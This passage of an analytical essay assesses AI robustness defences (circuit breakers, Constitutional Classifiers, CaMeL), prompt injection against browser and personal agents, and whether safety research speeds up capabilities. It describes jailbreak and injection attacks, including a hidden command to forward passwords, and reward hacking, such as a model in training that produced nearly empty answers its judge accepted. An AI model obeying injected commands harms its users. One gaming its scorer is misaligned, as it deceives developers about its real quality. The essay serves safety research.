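Researchers have measured these effects more directly for some newer defences. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, including Hendrycks, 2024) describes a defence meant to work without being updated for each new attack. There may be countless ways to ask for something harmful, but to succeed they all have to make the model produce harmful text. The method therefore looks for the model's internal activity associated with producing such text and disrupts it.

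It needs two sets of examples, one of harmful responses and one of ordinary conversations. Training compares the model's internal activity with that of a frozen copy of the original, and minimizes

c₁ · max(0, cos(r, r′)) + c₂ · ‖s − s′‖

Here r and r′ are the activity of the original and the new model on harmful text, and s and s′ are their activity on ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the c₁ term pushes the new model's activity on harmful text away from the original model's direction. The c₂ term keeps the new model's activity on ordinary text close to the original's. During training, the weight c₁ gradually falls and c₂ rises.

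Zou and colleagues tested the resulting models with harmful requests, made plainly and through nine kinds of attack. For Mistral 7B, an open model, the average success rate of these requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Its average on a set of general capability tests stayed at 65.4%, and its score on a conversation test fell from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10. For Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the general average fell from 68.8% to 68.3%. An adversarially trained version of Mistral did worse than Zou and colleagues' version on all three measures. Harmful requests succeeded 31.7% of the time, and it scored 61.2% on the general tests and 6.00 on the conversation test. It had also gone through less of the usual chat training, which may account for some of the difference.

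The flat capability scores are expected, because a method that explicitly trains a model to behave as before on ordinary text is unlikely to make it much better or much worse at ordinary tasks. Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling internal activity, may be an exception. It scored 71.9% on the general tests, three points above the original, and attacks succeeded only 0.8% of the time. Circuit breakers alone had lowered the score slightly, so the improvement presumably came from something else in the combination. If so, sharing that part would also give others a way to make models more capable.

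The robustness figures need more caution than the capability figures. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% attack success rate against these models, using a modified version of one attack. That attack requires more access to the model than a chatbot's users have.

### Defences outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate language models that check each prompt, and check each response as the main model writes it. They learn from large numbers of artificial examples, which another model generates from a "constitution", a list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content.

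In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to break it for prize money. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version refused more than 95% of a new set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real users' traffic and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. These modest increases were measured on the improved version, not on the prototype that people had tried to break.

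*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs 3.5% of the computation of the previous generation. It replaces most of the checking with a probe, a detector that monitors the main model's internal activity and takes little computation. A separate language model takes a closer look only when the probe detects something suspicious, which happens on about 5.5% of traffic. If the previous generation needed about as much computation as the original classifiers, the new system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

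It also seems to be more robust. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation, and that one took 30 hours to find. But the numbers are small, so the difference could be luck. At the old rate, testers would find three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

None of this changes the main model's capabilities. It does hurt people whose harmless requests the system blocks, and the average rate across all traffic probably understates how often this happens to some of them. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a working chemist may be blocked far more often than one time in 2,000. Attackers also get worse answers. Under two jailbreaks that got past the older classifiers, Claude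 Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test dropped from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, because the disguises that hide a request also impair the model's reasoning.

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, restricts what an agent may do. One model reads the user's request and writes a short computer program to carry it out. Another reads outside material such as emails, but can't use tools or change the program. Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting notes to everyone who attended, and the notes contain an outsider's hidden command to forward the user's passwords. The command has no effect because the program has no step for forwarding passwords.

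The outsider might still slip a false address into the list of people who attended. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system labels each piece of data with its origin and checks every use of a tool against a set of policies. A policy could forbid sending private notes to an address that came from an untrusted document. CaMeL treats the language model as a black box, so its protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack. The protection can still fail if there are flaws in the policies or the program that enforces them. The plans use a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

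An agent that fixes its plan beforehand also can't easily handle some useful requests, such as "do whatever this email asks", where the next step depends on what it reads. Still, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL gives up comparatively little usefulness. It also reports that CaMeL is far more secure on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, than simpler defences such as marking outside text as untrusted.

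These newer defences have little direct effect on capabilities because circuit breakers preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, and classifiers and CaMeL don't retrain the main model at all. This is unrelated to the old trade-off in image models. The defences may still make AI products more valuable, but that is a separate, economic effect. The clearest gains in capability came from AdvProp, FreeLB and ALUM, which were designed to produce them.

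| Method | Gain in robustness | Effect on general capability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of image classifiers | Large against the kind of attack used in training | Usually lower accuracy on ordinary pictures; small gains for some large networks under mild attacks | Up to about ten times as much training computation |
| DiffPure | 43% accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures | Accuracy on portraits fell from 99.43% to 94% | An image generator has to process every picture |
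| AdvProp | Fewer errors on distorted and difficult pictures; judged by accuracy, not by resistance to attackers | ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2% | Extra computation in training, none in use |
| Robust ImageNet networks, adapted to new tasks | Resistance to small changes before adaptation | Lower on ImageNet, equal or better on most other tasks | Adversarial training of the original network |
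| FreeLB | More stable answers when embeddings change | GLUE average rose by 1.1 points for BERT-base and 0.3 for RoBERTa-large | Several passes through the model per training step |
| ALUM | ANLI score rose from 49.7% to 57.0%, which may reflect capability | Up by 0.7 points on a sentence-reasoning test for RoBERTa-large | Adversarial steps take 1.5 times as long |
| Circuit breakers | Attack success on Mistral 7B fell from 76.7% to 9.8%; a later attack succeeded every time | Almost none | A round of extra training, nothing in use |
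| Constitutional Classifiers | Share of jailbreak attempts refused rose from 14% to over 95% | Main model unchanged; 0.38% more of users' traffic refused | 23.7% more computation in use |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts fell from 0.019 to 0.005 | Main model unchanged; 0.05% of traffic refused | 3.5% of the previous generation's computation |
| CaMeL | Much more secure than simpler defences on AgentDojo | Main model unchanged; a modest loss of usefulness | Someone has to write and maintain the policies |

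## Could robustness speed up AI through products and training signals?

A filter that blocks prompt injections may help a company sell agents and spend the proceeds on a stronger model, even though the filter itself does not improve a model's reasoning. Robustness can also help during training, because a developer can train a model for longer if the model can't fool whatever scores its answers. Comparing a model's benchmark scores with and without a defence would not reveal either effect.

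### Christiano and Hendrycks on product value

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training with human feedback, accepted in a 2023 online discussion with Dan Hendrycks that some robustness research has no side effects on capability. But he argued that unreliability was keeping machine learning out of many applications, so any work that made practical systems more robust would also make them more commercially valuable.

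Hendrycks replied that a more valuable product is not the same as a more capable model. He agreed that companies are more likely to deploy systems they consider safe, and that this could bring dangerous AI closer. But he thought the effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He added that worrying about it "proves too much", because even talking about AI's dangers draws attention to AI and might attract investment.

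That last argument counts against a rule of avoiding all research with any commercial benefit. It doesn't show that the benefit of robustness is small, since someone who ignores tiny effects can still count large ones. Part of the disagreement is also about what "capability" means. Christiano thought it was confusing to use the word for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term.

Whether robustness speeds up AI through the market is a question of fact. Robustness would have to bring in customers or let companies charge more, and the companies would then have to use some of that money to spend more on improving their models' capabilities than they otherwise would have.

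### Did companies wait for robust agents?

Agents are a good test of Christiano's claim, because giving an agent more abilities also gives attackers more ways to misuse it. If prompt injection had blocked sales completely, companies would have kept agents off the market until they solved it.

OpenAI released browser agents before it had solved prompt injection. The *Operator System Card*, its safety report for one of these agents, listed prompt injection among the risks. To reduce the risks, OpenAI had the agent refuse some high-risk tasks and ask for confirmation before critical actions, and it added monitoring. When OpenAI later launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", according to *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Two months later, in a post announcing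 a security update for the agent's existing users, OpenAI wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI has since described an attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked half the time in tests when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

Anthropic started more cautiously. It first offered its browser agent to only 1,000 subscribers because it wanted to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release, according to *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025). Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic also blocked the agent from financial websites.

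That November, Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on its Max plan and wrote that better robustness had informed the decision. An automated attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time against the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. Anthropic warned that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk, but by 18 December it had extended access to all its paid plans.

This is good evidence for Christiano's claim, since a developer named robustness as a reason for selling a product more widely. It also supports the distinction Hendrycks drew. Replacing the original safeguards with new ones cut the attacker's success rate against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 10.7% to 2.0%. This gave Anthropic a more saleable agent without making the model more capable.

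In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* credited the company's defences with giving it the confidence for a general release. Paying customers already had access by then, so the more important change was that the agent no longer needed approval for every action. A classifier now compares planned actions with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Anthropic says the agent can also visit financial websites if the user gives permission.

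Anthropic's later tests suggest that it widened access in 2025 with less protection than it thought, because the test it relied on was too easy. Stronger attacks, written by professional testers, succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. They succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against the newest models with current safeguards. Passing a weak test can therefore let a company expand into a market even without a strong defence, at least until attackers do better than the testers.

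Neither company made robustness a condition for selling agents at all. Robustness seems to have had more influence on how many people could use the agents, which websites the agents could visit and how often a person had to approve their actions.

### Muse and Dots

The personal agents that came out in September 2026 fit this pattern. Meta (2026) introduced Muse as an agent that can send emails, book travel, negotiate and shop for its user. Meta called Muse secure and described several protections. Muse runs on its own virtual machine, and a separate agent called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. It pays with a card number that works only once, and it checks with the user before sending an email or buying something.

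These measures limit what a successful attack can achieve. They don't show how often an attack would succeed, and Meta's announcement gave no attack success rate and did not mention prompt injection. Much of the protection depends on Sentinel, so its robustness matters as much as Muse's. If Sentinel reads text that an attacker has written, the attacker may be able to fool both models.

Asking the user is not a complete solution either. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives recognized that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and carries out less risky ones that the user has already authorized. Robustness has clear commercial value here because each action the agent can safely take alone saves the user an interruption.

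OpenAI launched its Dots later that month, with similar promises. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer. Users can set rules for what a dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. Robustness was still uneven when OpenAI released them. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 did well against attacks typed directly into a chat, but worse against those that arrived through tools and outside content. A personal agent that reads email is exposed to the second kind.

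Some potential customers stayed away. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026) that he would love to have such an agent but did not trust Muse or Dots with his email or bank details. He saw tremendous commercial value in the products and thought technology companies had rushed them to market. Christiano's argument fits people like Kovetz well, since more robust agents would win them over, but companies found it worthwhile to launch without these customers.

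### How large is the commercial effect?

Product launches show that robustness has some commercial value, but not how much it speeds up the development of more capable models. A simple calculation gives an idea of what would make the effect large or small. Suppose a company's spending on computation triples every year, and suppose more robust products let it spend a constant 10% more than it otherwise would. It then reaches any given level of spending earlier by

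ln(1.1) / ln(3) ≈ 0.087 years

or about one month. If robustness doubled its spending instead, the company would be ahead by ln(2)/ln(3), or about seven and a half months. Hendrycks's "very small" is therefore reasonable if robustness adds a little to revenue that is growing quickly anyway. It would be wrong if most of the market for agents depended on solving prompt injection.

The figure may be nearer the low end for two reasons. First, a company with a more robust agent may take customers from its rivals without making the industry much richer. Second, investors already fund much of AI development because they expect agents to succeed, so robustness that arrives on schedule may only justify that funding without attracting more.

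Some of the value also comes from ordinary reliability. Axios mentions that Summer Yue of Meta gave an agent called OpenClaw access to email and later said it had deleted files. A model that withstands every attack could still make such a mistake. Defences like a classifier that checks actions against the user's request may help prevent both attacks and mistakes, so it is hard to say how much of an agent's commercial success is due to adversarial robustness.

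Robustness can speed up AI more directly when the AI company uses its own products. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. Anthropic says that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, and that the added access makes its developers more productive. These developers build AI systems, so their extra productivity could advance capabilities without any increase in sales. Anthropic doesn't separate resistance to attack from other safety improvements or give a figure for the productivity gain. Still, Hendrycks's comparison with direct capability work is harder to apply here, because a safeguard that lets an agent do more capability research directly supports that work.

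Anthropic also points out that risk depends on how much damage a failure could do, which grows as agents gain more access. If a defence makes attacks ten times less likely to succeed, and the company responds by giving the agent access that makes each successful attack ten times as harmful, the agent becomes more useful but the expected damage stays the same.

### Scorers that are harder to exploit

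The training signals come from the helper models that FAR.AI raised concerns about in its agenda, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The scorer might be a reward model, another language model acting as a judge, or a set of tests that a program has to pass.

Early in training, answers that score higher are usually better. As training continues, the model exploits more of the scorer's flaws, and eventually the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. The developer then has to stop training, repair the scorer or keep the model close to its starting point. With a scorer that is harder to exploit, the model can learn more before quality starts to fall.

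A more robust training signal can improve a model's abilities and not just its score. Suppose a model earns a reward when its program gives the right output for three known inputs. It can learn to store the three answers. If the developer also tests the program on inputs the model can't see, only programs that solve the problem earn the reward, so the same amount of training teaches the model more programming.

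Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. People's ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected or trained for answers that a smaller model rated highly, and checked the quality with the large one. When they generated several answers and picked the one with the highest rating, the true score roughly followed

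R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers are from what the original model would have written. The constant α describes how quickly quality improves at the start, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off as the search finds answers that the scorer overrates. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar formula with log d in place of the second d.

The true score is highest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α is 2 and β is 0.25, the best place to stop is d = 4, with a true score of 4. Suppose the developer makes the scorer more robust, halving its exploitability β and leaving α unchanged. The best stopping distance and the true score there both double to 8.

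Large developers have met this limit in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a leading open reasoning model. For mathematics and coding, DeepSeek scored answers mainly by fixed rules, such as comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code. It avoided learned reward models for large-scale reasoning training because the model being trained might exploit them. The last stage of training took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used a reward model based on people's preferences only in the final 400 because it had found that more steps could lead to such exploitation.

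A more robust reward model would presumably have let DeepSeek use that signal for longer. Robustness might matter most for work with no answer key, such as writing a research plan, where developers can't fall back on fixed rules. This is an inference, since DeepSeek did not compare its reward model with a hardened one.

Judges can fail badly enough to ruin a training run. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges often marked nearly empty answers as correct. During one run, the model in training stopped solving problems and produced such answers instead, because its judge kept accepting them. Zhao and colleagues then trained a judge on nearly empty answers labelled as wrong, and it made this mistake far less often.

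The closest thing to a direct test is *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write poor answers that a reward model would overrate. They then added these answers to the reward model's training data, the same cycle of attack and retraining used for spam filters. Language models trained with the retrained reward model performed better than those trained with a conventional one, and their training was more stable.

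In this experiment, adversarial training of one model improved another, as the argument predicts. But the improvement was in the kind of answer quality that reward models rate, which may have little to do with reasoning or planning. Measuring the effect on general capability would require training two copies of a model with equal computation, one with an ordinary scorer and one with a hardened scorer, and comparing them on tasks that neither scorer had rated.

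### The same work helps safety

Gleave and McLean cared about robust reward models because a powerful system that learns to exploit its reward model may pursue different goals from its developers. It is hard to make reward models robust without also improving capabilities. A reward model that rejects bad answers even when they look good steers the system away from deceiving people, but also towards doing the task well, which makes it more useful.

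A developer has some choice in how to use a better scorer. In the example above, αd is the quality the model would reach if it never exploited the scorer, and βd² is the quality it loses through exploitation. With the original scorer, the loss at the best stopping point was 0.25 × 4², or 4. With the hardened scorer, a developer who still stops at d = 4 gets a true score of 6 instead of 4, and the loss falls to 2. A developer who continues to the new best point gets a true score of 8, but the loss rises to 0.125 × 8², or 8. This more capable model loses twice as much quality to exploitation as the original did, even though its scorer is more robust.

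Developers have a commercial reason to favour the longer run, because it produces the better model. They also have a commercial reason to harden their scorers without help from safety researchers, since a model that learns to cheat wastes expensive computation. A safety researcher's work on scorers therefore speeds up capabilities only where it produces progress that developers would have made later, or not at all, on their own.

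## Should safety researchers avoid work that also advances capabilities?

A reward model that is harder to exploit can make AI both safer and more capable. Someone who knows how to build one has to decide whether the added safety is worth speeding up capabilities. Safety researchers disagree about how to decide, but many start from the idea that people can reduce the dangers of technology by influencing the order in which inventions arrive.

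### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in 2002, according to *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024), although the idea is older. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because some country or company would evade any ban. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, so he wanted to slow dangerous ones and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors to arrive before biological weapons spread. He regarded an advance that helped attackers and defenders equally as roughly neutral for security.

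Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, among the technologies to speed up. He recognized its dangers but thought humanity would have to face them eventually, and that a superintelligence could help with other threats. Safety researchers who apply his principle today generally want more capable AI to come later, so people can accept the principle and still disagree about which technologies to speed up.

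Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest advancing defences, safety features and substitutes. Low-emission energy is a substitute because it replaces fuels that warm the climate. The approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible. They offer it as one way to generate policy options, which governments should then weigh more broadly. They renamed the approach *Risk-sensitive innovation* when they published the work in a journal (2024).

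A funder can support vaccines without supporting biological weapons, but a single machine learning training method can improve both safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore apply Bostrom's idea to individual methods in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They ask for differential safety progress, meaning that a method should improve safety more than the added capability would have by default.

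### Moving along the trendline or shifting it

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the difference with anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model learned from. A classifier trained on animals should notice that a picture of a truck doesn't belong to any of its classes. The detector gives each picture a score, with higher scores for stranger pictures. Researchers usually report how well it does as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve shows how many anomalies the detector catches for each rate of false alarms. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

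AUROC = P( score of a random anomaly > score of a random ordinary input )

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Suppose two trucks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two animals score 0.6 and 0.2. The truck has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted how well image classifiers detect anomalies, measured by AUROC, against their accuracy on ImageNet. More accurate classifiers tended to detect anomalies better, so the points rose along a line. A researcher can therefore get a better safety score just by making a classifier more accurate, which moves it along the line. A method that improves detection without changing accuracy moves the classifier above the line. If other people can apply the method to their own models, the whole line shifts upwards.

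In a 2022 discussion of the same data, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside extended the line to 100% accuracy, where it reached an AUROC of only about 88%. A classifier that never mislabelled an ordinary picture would still give the higher score to the wrong picture in about one pair in eight. If this projection is right, greater accuracy alone can't solve anomaly detection.

An invented line that also reaches 88% shows how to separate the two kinds of progress:

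AUROC = 48 + 0.4 × accuracy

A classifier with 70% accuracy should have an AUROC of 76%. Suppose a new method raises its accuracy to 75% and its AUROC to 82%. The line predicts 78% at the new accuracy, so two of the six points come from capability and four are differential safety progress. In general,

differential progress = ΔS − b × ΔA

where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔA is the change in accuracy and b is the slope of the line.

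The 88% figure assumes the line stays straight beyond the models Hendrycks and Woodside plotted. The line also compares different models, so it doesn't prove that making one model more accurate would improve its detection by the predicted amount. Their broader point doesn't depend on the exact number, because the plot included methods that did better than the line predicted.

For adversarial robustness, the slope depends on the test. *Safetywashing* found a positive slope for ANLI and a negative one for small pixel changes. When the slope is negative, a method can have no capabilities externality and still achieve nothing new. If b is −1, a defence that gains three points of robustness and loses three points of accuracy has made zero differential progress, because it has only moved along the line towards lower accuracy. A developer could have got the same result by strengthening ordinary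 adversarial training.

Hendrycks accepted that measurements should decide what counts as safety research. He wrote that if adversarial robustness became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would start working on it and safety researchers should work on something else. AdvProp, which used adversarially altered images to raise accuracy by less than a percentage point, was a small step in that direction.

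### Hendrycks and Christiano on the decision rule

In their 2023 discussion, Hendrycks and Paul Christiano disagreed about product value and about how researchers should choose projects. Hendrycks distinguished what makes a choice right from the procedure people should follow when choosing. For example, a hospital's goal is healthy patients, but it may require surgeons to complete a checklist even when they feel sure they don't need it.

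Hendrycks wanted a better balance between safety and capabilities, but he did not want researchers to choose projects by estimating that balance. The effects are uncertain, companies have large incentives to build superhuman models, and researchers under competitive pressure can convince themselves that their work helps. He therefore wanted researchers to aim for minimal effects on general capabilities, which they can measure. He thought this was especially important if safety research was to grow into a large field.

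Christiano preferred to weigh costs against benefits and scored a project roughly as

value = S − X × T

where S is the safety progress, T is how much the project speeds up AI, and X is how bad the speed-up is compared with the safety gained. He thought that ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities were better than one unit of safety with none. A unit here is an advance that takes about the same labour to find in either field.

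If each unit of capabilities cancels one unit of T, the mixed project is worth 10 − X and the pure one is worth 1. Christiano's preference for the mixed project then holds when X is below 9. If X is between 9 and 10, the mixed project does some good but less than the pure one, and above 10 it does net harm. A literal ratio of safety to capabilities would favour the pure project whatever the value of X, because that project adds nothing to capabilities.

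Christiano didn't give a value for X. In a related forum debate, one contributor estimated the cost of capabilities externalities as a share of the value of safety work:

cost / benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, which the contributor put at 1% to 10%. B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore externalities, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The contributor guessed 10%. C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month, and the contributor guessed 10. On these estimates, the harm from speeding up capabilities cancels between 1% and 10% of the benefit of the safety research.

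If A is 10%, work that would move safety research forward by a month would move the much larger field of AI forward by only about three days. Under the same guesses, X, the harm of one unit, is A × C, or 0.1 × 10, which equals 1. On these numbers, Christiano's mixed project is worth 9 and the pure one is worth 1. With A at 10%, X would reach 9 only if losing a month were 90 times as bad as gaining a month of safety research is good.

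These figures are guesses, and the contributor thought the main disagreement was about B. Some people in the safety community seemed to put B at 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work. If A is 10% and C is 10, a B of 100% cancels the benefit of safety research, and a B of 1,000% makes the harm ten times the benefit. Someone who believes safety researchers have unusually good ideas about how to build AI should therefore worry much more than someone who thinks their ideas are ordinary.

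B varies greatly between robustness projects. It is probably close to zero for filters that leave the main model unchanged and much higher for better reward models. The two rules would therefore allow many of the same robustness projects but differ on work such as reward models, longer reasoning and difficult text written by people.

### How much could safety research speed up AI?

Christiano also estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even adding 10% more people to capabilities research would probably speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters so much. Safety researchers would have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to do so.

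If powerful AI were otherwise ten years away, a 1% speed-up would bring it forward by about five weeks, and a 3% speed-up by about three and a half months. Christiano called his estimate a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case. He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building bigger models just to study their dangers sooner. Building them would speed up AI much more than an accidental side effect would, and safety researchers could often do the same work later, when such models existed anyway.

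Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point about waiting. Some researchers want to improve reasoning, for example, because some safety problems can only be studied in models that reason well. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that other people are already working on general capabilities, so safety researchers can work on other problems and use the better models when they arrive.

Avoiding externalities also limits safety research. The contributor who proposed the formula thought that giving up 30% of possible safety topics would do at least two to four times as much harm as cutting all safety work by 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and the best ideas there would run out sooner. This is a strong objection to a strict rule if many useful topics have externalities, but a weaker one if Hendrycks is right that many neglected topics have none.

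The worry about motivated reasoning is plausible but hard to test. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that most of the ways current research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so researchers can argue for almost any conclusion and will want to conclude that their own work is good. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* raised the same suspicion about a common excuse, that someone else would soon make the same advance. The writer mostly agreed with the excuse and, after deciding against capabilities projects, had repeatedly seen other people carry them out. But nobody seemed to have studied the question systematically.

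A rule based on measurements also leaves room for motivated reasoning. A researcher with a method like that of Salman and colleagues could report the loss of accuracy on ImageNet and leave out the gains on other tasks.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, objected to this way of weighing safety against capability. In his simplified example, making powerful AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four tasks that each take 25 years, no matter how many people are hired. Suppose powerful AI is 26 years away. A project that completes 50 person-years of the parallel work but brings AI forward by two years would leave only 24 years, too few to finish any of the four long tasks, even though the project may look worthwhile.

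The contributor with the formula replied that Soares had offered no real evidence that alignment research is more sequential than capabilities research. Soares's numbers also fit poorly with current forecasts. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, nobody will finish a 25-year task in time, even without losing a few weeks. His argument is stronger for shorter tasks that extra staff can't speed up much, such as passing a law or negotiating an international agreement.

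### Training with human feedback as a precedent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that may have sped up AI. Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to get simple alignment methods working before they can learn how those methods fail, and that more ambitious methods use many of the same parts.

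Hendrycks saw a warning in InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. He said an alignment team's work on the model had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have, and that ChatGPT had then pushed Google to compete harder and brought billions of dollars into AI.

In the comments on Christiano's post, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of its success to human feedback. Christiano found the figure implausible until the critic explained that it was out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He then agreed that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He thought powerful AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI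 had never released ChatGPT.

The critic thought the new money would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards that goal. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives roughly three to ten weeks. Ten weeks is about twice the five weeks that Christiano's 1% estimate implies for the entire safety field over ten years. A small average effect therefore doesn't rule out a large effect from one unusually successful method.

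Much of the disagreement was over whether ChatGPT would have succeeded without human feedback. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked almost as well, and that ChatGPT's free and convenient interface mattered more. His critic cited Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved aggressively towards users, as an example of what happens without human feedback, and called it economically unviable. But this argument relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Others compared two versions of GPT-3.5, of which only the later was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI might also have changed the training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

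Christiano put his own contribution much lower. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argued that safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly when they meant to, especially through OpenAI's training of GPT-3. If he is right, the work on human feedback is weak evidence that safety research speeds up AI a lot by accident.

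These estimates also cover only the downside. Whether human feedback was worth a delay of several weeks, or not even one day, depends on how much it helped later safety research, which nobody in the exchange estimated. Human feedback is also an imperfect precedent for robustness, because training on people's preferences tends to make a model more useful. A hardened reward model has the same built-in link to usefulness, but a defence against faint changes to pixels does not.

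### Do small advances compound?

Conjecture, an AI safety company, thought Christiano's reasoning understated the harm of early advances. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), it argued that progress compounds, so a small advance now could bring dangerous AI much sooner.

A commenter replied that exponential growth has no such effect. Suppose capability grows as

C(t) = C₀ e^(kt)

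and someone makes a discovery that multiplies capability by 1 + g. Capability then reaches any later level sooner by

ln(1 + g) / k

If capability doubles every year, k is ln 2, and a 1% improvement saves 0.014 years, or about five days, whether it comes now or five years from now. The gap between the curves grows when measured in capability but stays constant in time. The commenter also noticed that the "small" improvement in Conjecture's graph cut the time remaining before catastrophe by between a third and a half.

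Another commenter suggested that early advances might matter more if growth is faster than exponential. This could happen if better AI also makes AI research faster. For example, if the growth rate of capability is itself proportional to capability, then

dC/dt = kC²

and the time until capability grows without limit is 1/(kC). A 1% improvement shortens that time by about 1%, which is 36 days if ten years remain but less than four days if one year remains. Real capability can't become infinite, but the model shows when Conjecture's argument could work. Early advances do disproportionate harm if they speed up later research, not merely because they raise the starting point.

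Conjecture had other reasons for demanding strong evidence before anyone advances capabilities in the name of safety. Capabilities work brings money and prestige, so people will look harder for arguments in its favour. Any group can also go ahead without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic group may decide for everyone. A commenter who had worked on two alignment teams said the incentives there were different, because colleagues felt uncomfortable about contributing to a possible catastrophe and their friends expected them to work on safety. Both accounts could be accurate, since researchers at companies that sell AI answer to different people than researchers at universities do.

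### Speeding up some capabilities on purpose

Some safety researchers now want to advance certain capabilities deliberately so that AI systems can help make later systems safe. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that handing safety research to AI is safer while the AI is still relatively weak. The AI would have to be aligned and good at both AI research and messy conceptual problems, so they suggest improving the skills that alignment research needs without raising general capability too much. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, has proposed making AI better at strategy so that it might help arrange a pause in AI development, although he warned that this could also make things worse.

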